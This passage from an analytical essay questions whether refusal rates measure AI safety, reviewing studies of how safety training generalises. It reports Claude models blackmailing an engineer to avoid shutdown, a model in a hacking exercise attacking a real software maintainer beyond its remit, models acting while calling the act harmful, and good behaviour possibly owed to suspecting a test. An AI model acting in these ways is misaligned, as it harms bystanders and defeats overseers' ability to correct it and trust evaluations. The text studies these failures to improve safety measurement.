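The insecure-code models got worse in situations where nobody was counting refusals. A related problem arises when developers try to improve a model and it improves only in the situations they measure.

Anthropic saw this in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, models with access to company email learned that an engineer was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair, and some of them blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the training meant to make Claude harmless consisted of chats without software tools. This was good enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not carry over well to models that use tools to act.

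Several remedies were tried on Claude Sonnet 4, and the results were averaged over three dilemmas, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
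| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that looks for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in this audit. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

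In multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) terms, this looks like a method effect, because the score changed only under the method that resembled the training, as with Cronbach and Meehl's coached pupils. This reading is uncertain because the audit covers more kinds of misbehaviour than the three dilemmas do, so blackmail may have become rarer everywhere while other faults stayed the same. Still, Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

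Refusal tests are open to the same effect when, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuning data includes example refusals of similar requests.

The last row of the table is just as important, and it supports the opposite conclusion. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, with no tools and no threat of shutdown. Yet training on this data matched the best result from the test-like dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best of those compared on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Training on conversation had changed how the model acted with tools, as one would expect if a safe disposition exists and training can reach it.

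The transfer depended mostly on the quality of the answers, and the subject of ethical advice did little by itself. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Kutasov and colleagues believe the improvement came from explaining why some actions are better than others, and the drop from 15% to 3% with the test-like dilemmas supports this.

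Other indirect training also helped. In a different experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't designed to address blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary harmlessness training also helped somewhat, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests. The gains from the constitution documents persisted through further reinforcement learning.

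All of these results come from one company's tests of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues admit that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and they did not set out to compare refusal rates before and after training. But their experiments make it hard to interpret a refusal rate in only one way. Two models could refuse equally often in a chat, one because it had practised on similar requests and the other because it had learned reasons that also guide its behaviour elsewhere.

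### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

A model's stated judgement can also differ from what it does. The clearest evidence comes from an investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The investigation shows that this gap exists, but not how fine-tuning affects it, because it didn't study fine-tuning.

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.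 AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated tools. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise to the summary of past work that a model relies on in long tasks. They then either let the model continue or stopped it to ask about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

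After about four such edits, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise. Yet when it was left to continue, it carried on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Only a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and even then the model attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training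 data.

A question about harm is similar to a refusal test, since both present the model with a short, clear case and record what it writes. During a long job, however, a harmful step is one of many, and the model has to notice it without anyone pointing it out. Models' written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model.

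The investigation also shows that a model's behaviour in a task can be misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and the others in 0% to 32%. The two models that never did were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to carry out the attack, so its score is poor evidence of restraint. Claude Opus 5.5's reasons mostly concerned harm or the limits of the exercise. However, the newer Claude models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which may account for some of their good behaviour.

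When a model doesn't carry out a harmful step, the result is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a response with no apology. Anyone who uses task choices as the independent method in a multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix would have to record both whether the model stopped and why.

### Are these special cases?

A defender of refusal rates could accept all of this but argue that it has little to do with ordinary fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment needs training data that is harmful in a particular way. One study reviewed by Betley and colleagues found that at least 75% of the examples had to contain insecure code for it to appear. The models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and a law firm's contracts are much more like secure code than insecure code. Mythos 5 was working without its usual safeguards on a hacking task.

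A defender of refusal rates can add that they usually change along with other signs of safety. Among finished models, those that resist jailbreak prompts also tend not to carry out harmful agent tasks. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, a Mistral model trained on Dolly fulfilled more harmful requests and gave more toxic answers, on average, to requests for hate speech. Another study in Betley and colleagues' review found that emergent misalignment is weaker in models with safety training than in versions trained only to be helpful. Whatever teaches a model to refuse therefore seems to give some protection against other faults.

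This reply is probably right about how often the measures agree. When someone fine-tunes a small open model on Alpaca and its refusals collapse, its other safety scores will usually get worse too. But in Fraser and colleagues' Llama model, also trained on Dolly, the toxicity of the answers changed much less, although the model fulfilled many more of the requests.

A refusal test can also miss a substantial share of badly behaved models even when losing refusals correlates strongly with behaving worse in other ways. In an invented example of 1,000 fine-tuned models, 880 have no problems, 100 lose their refusals and behave worse in other ways, and 20 keep refusing but behave worse in other ways. The correlation between losing refusals and behaving worse is then 0.90, higher than almost any correlation between two real safety tests. Yet a refusal test would pass all 20 of the models that keep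 refusing but behave worse, which are a sixth of the badly behaved models. Every model that loses its refusals in this example also behaves worse, so the test's only errors are among the models it passes.

How rare the 20 are in practice depends on what people put in their training data, and flawed data can get there without an attacker. For example, a company may fine-tune a model on old customer-service advice without knowing how much of it was bad. Betley and colleagues mention a study in which training on incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, though many of the model's answers were incoherent as well.

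Providers could also make it more common for a model to keep refusing while its other behaviour gets worse, by protecting refusals separately. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's interface, it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before, the opposite of what happened with the open models. They think OpenAI had added extra safety measures to the process. The extra refusals are good for users, but if those measures act mainly on refusals, the refusal rate will stay high even when the customer's data makes the rest of the model's behaviour worse. OpenAI's measures did not prevent emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues found it by asking eight questions that no refusal benchmark would include.
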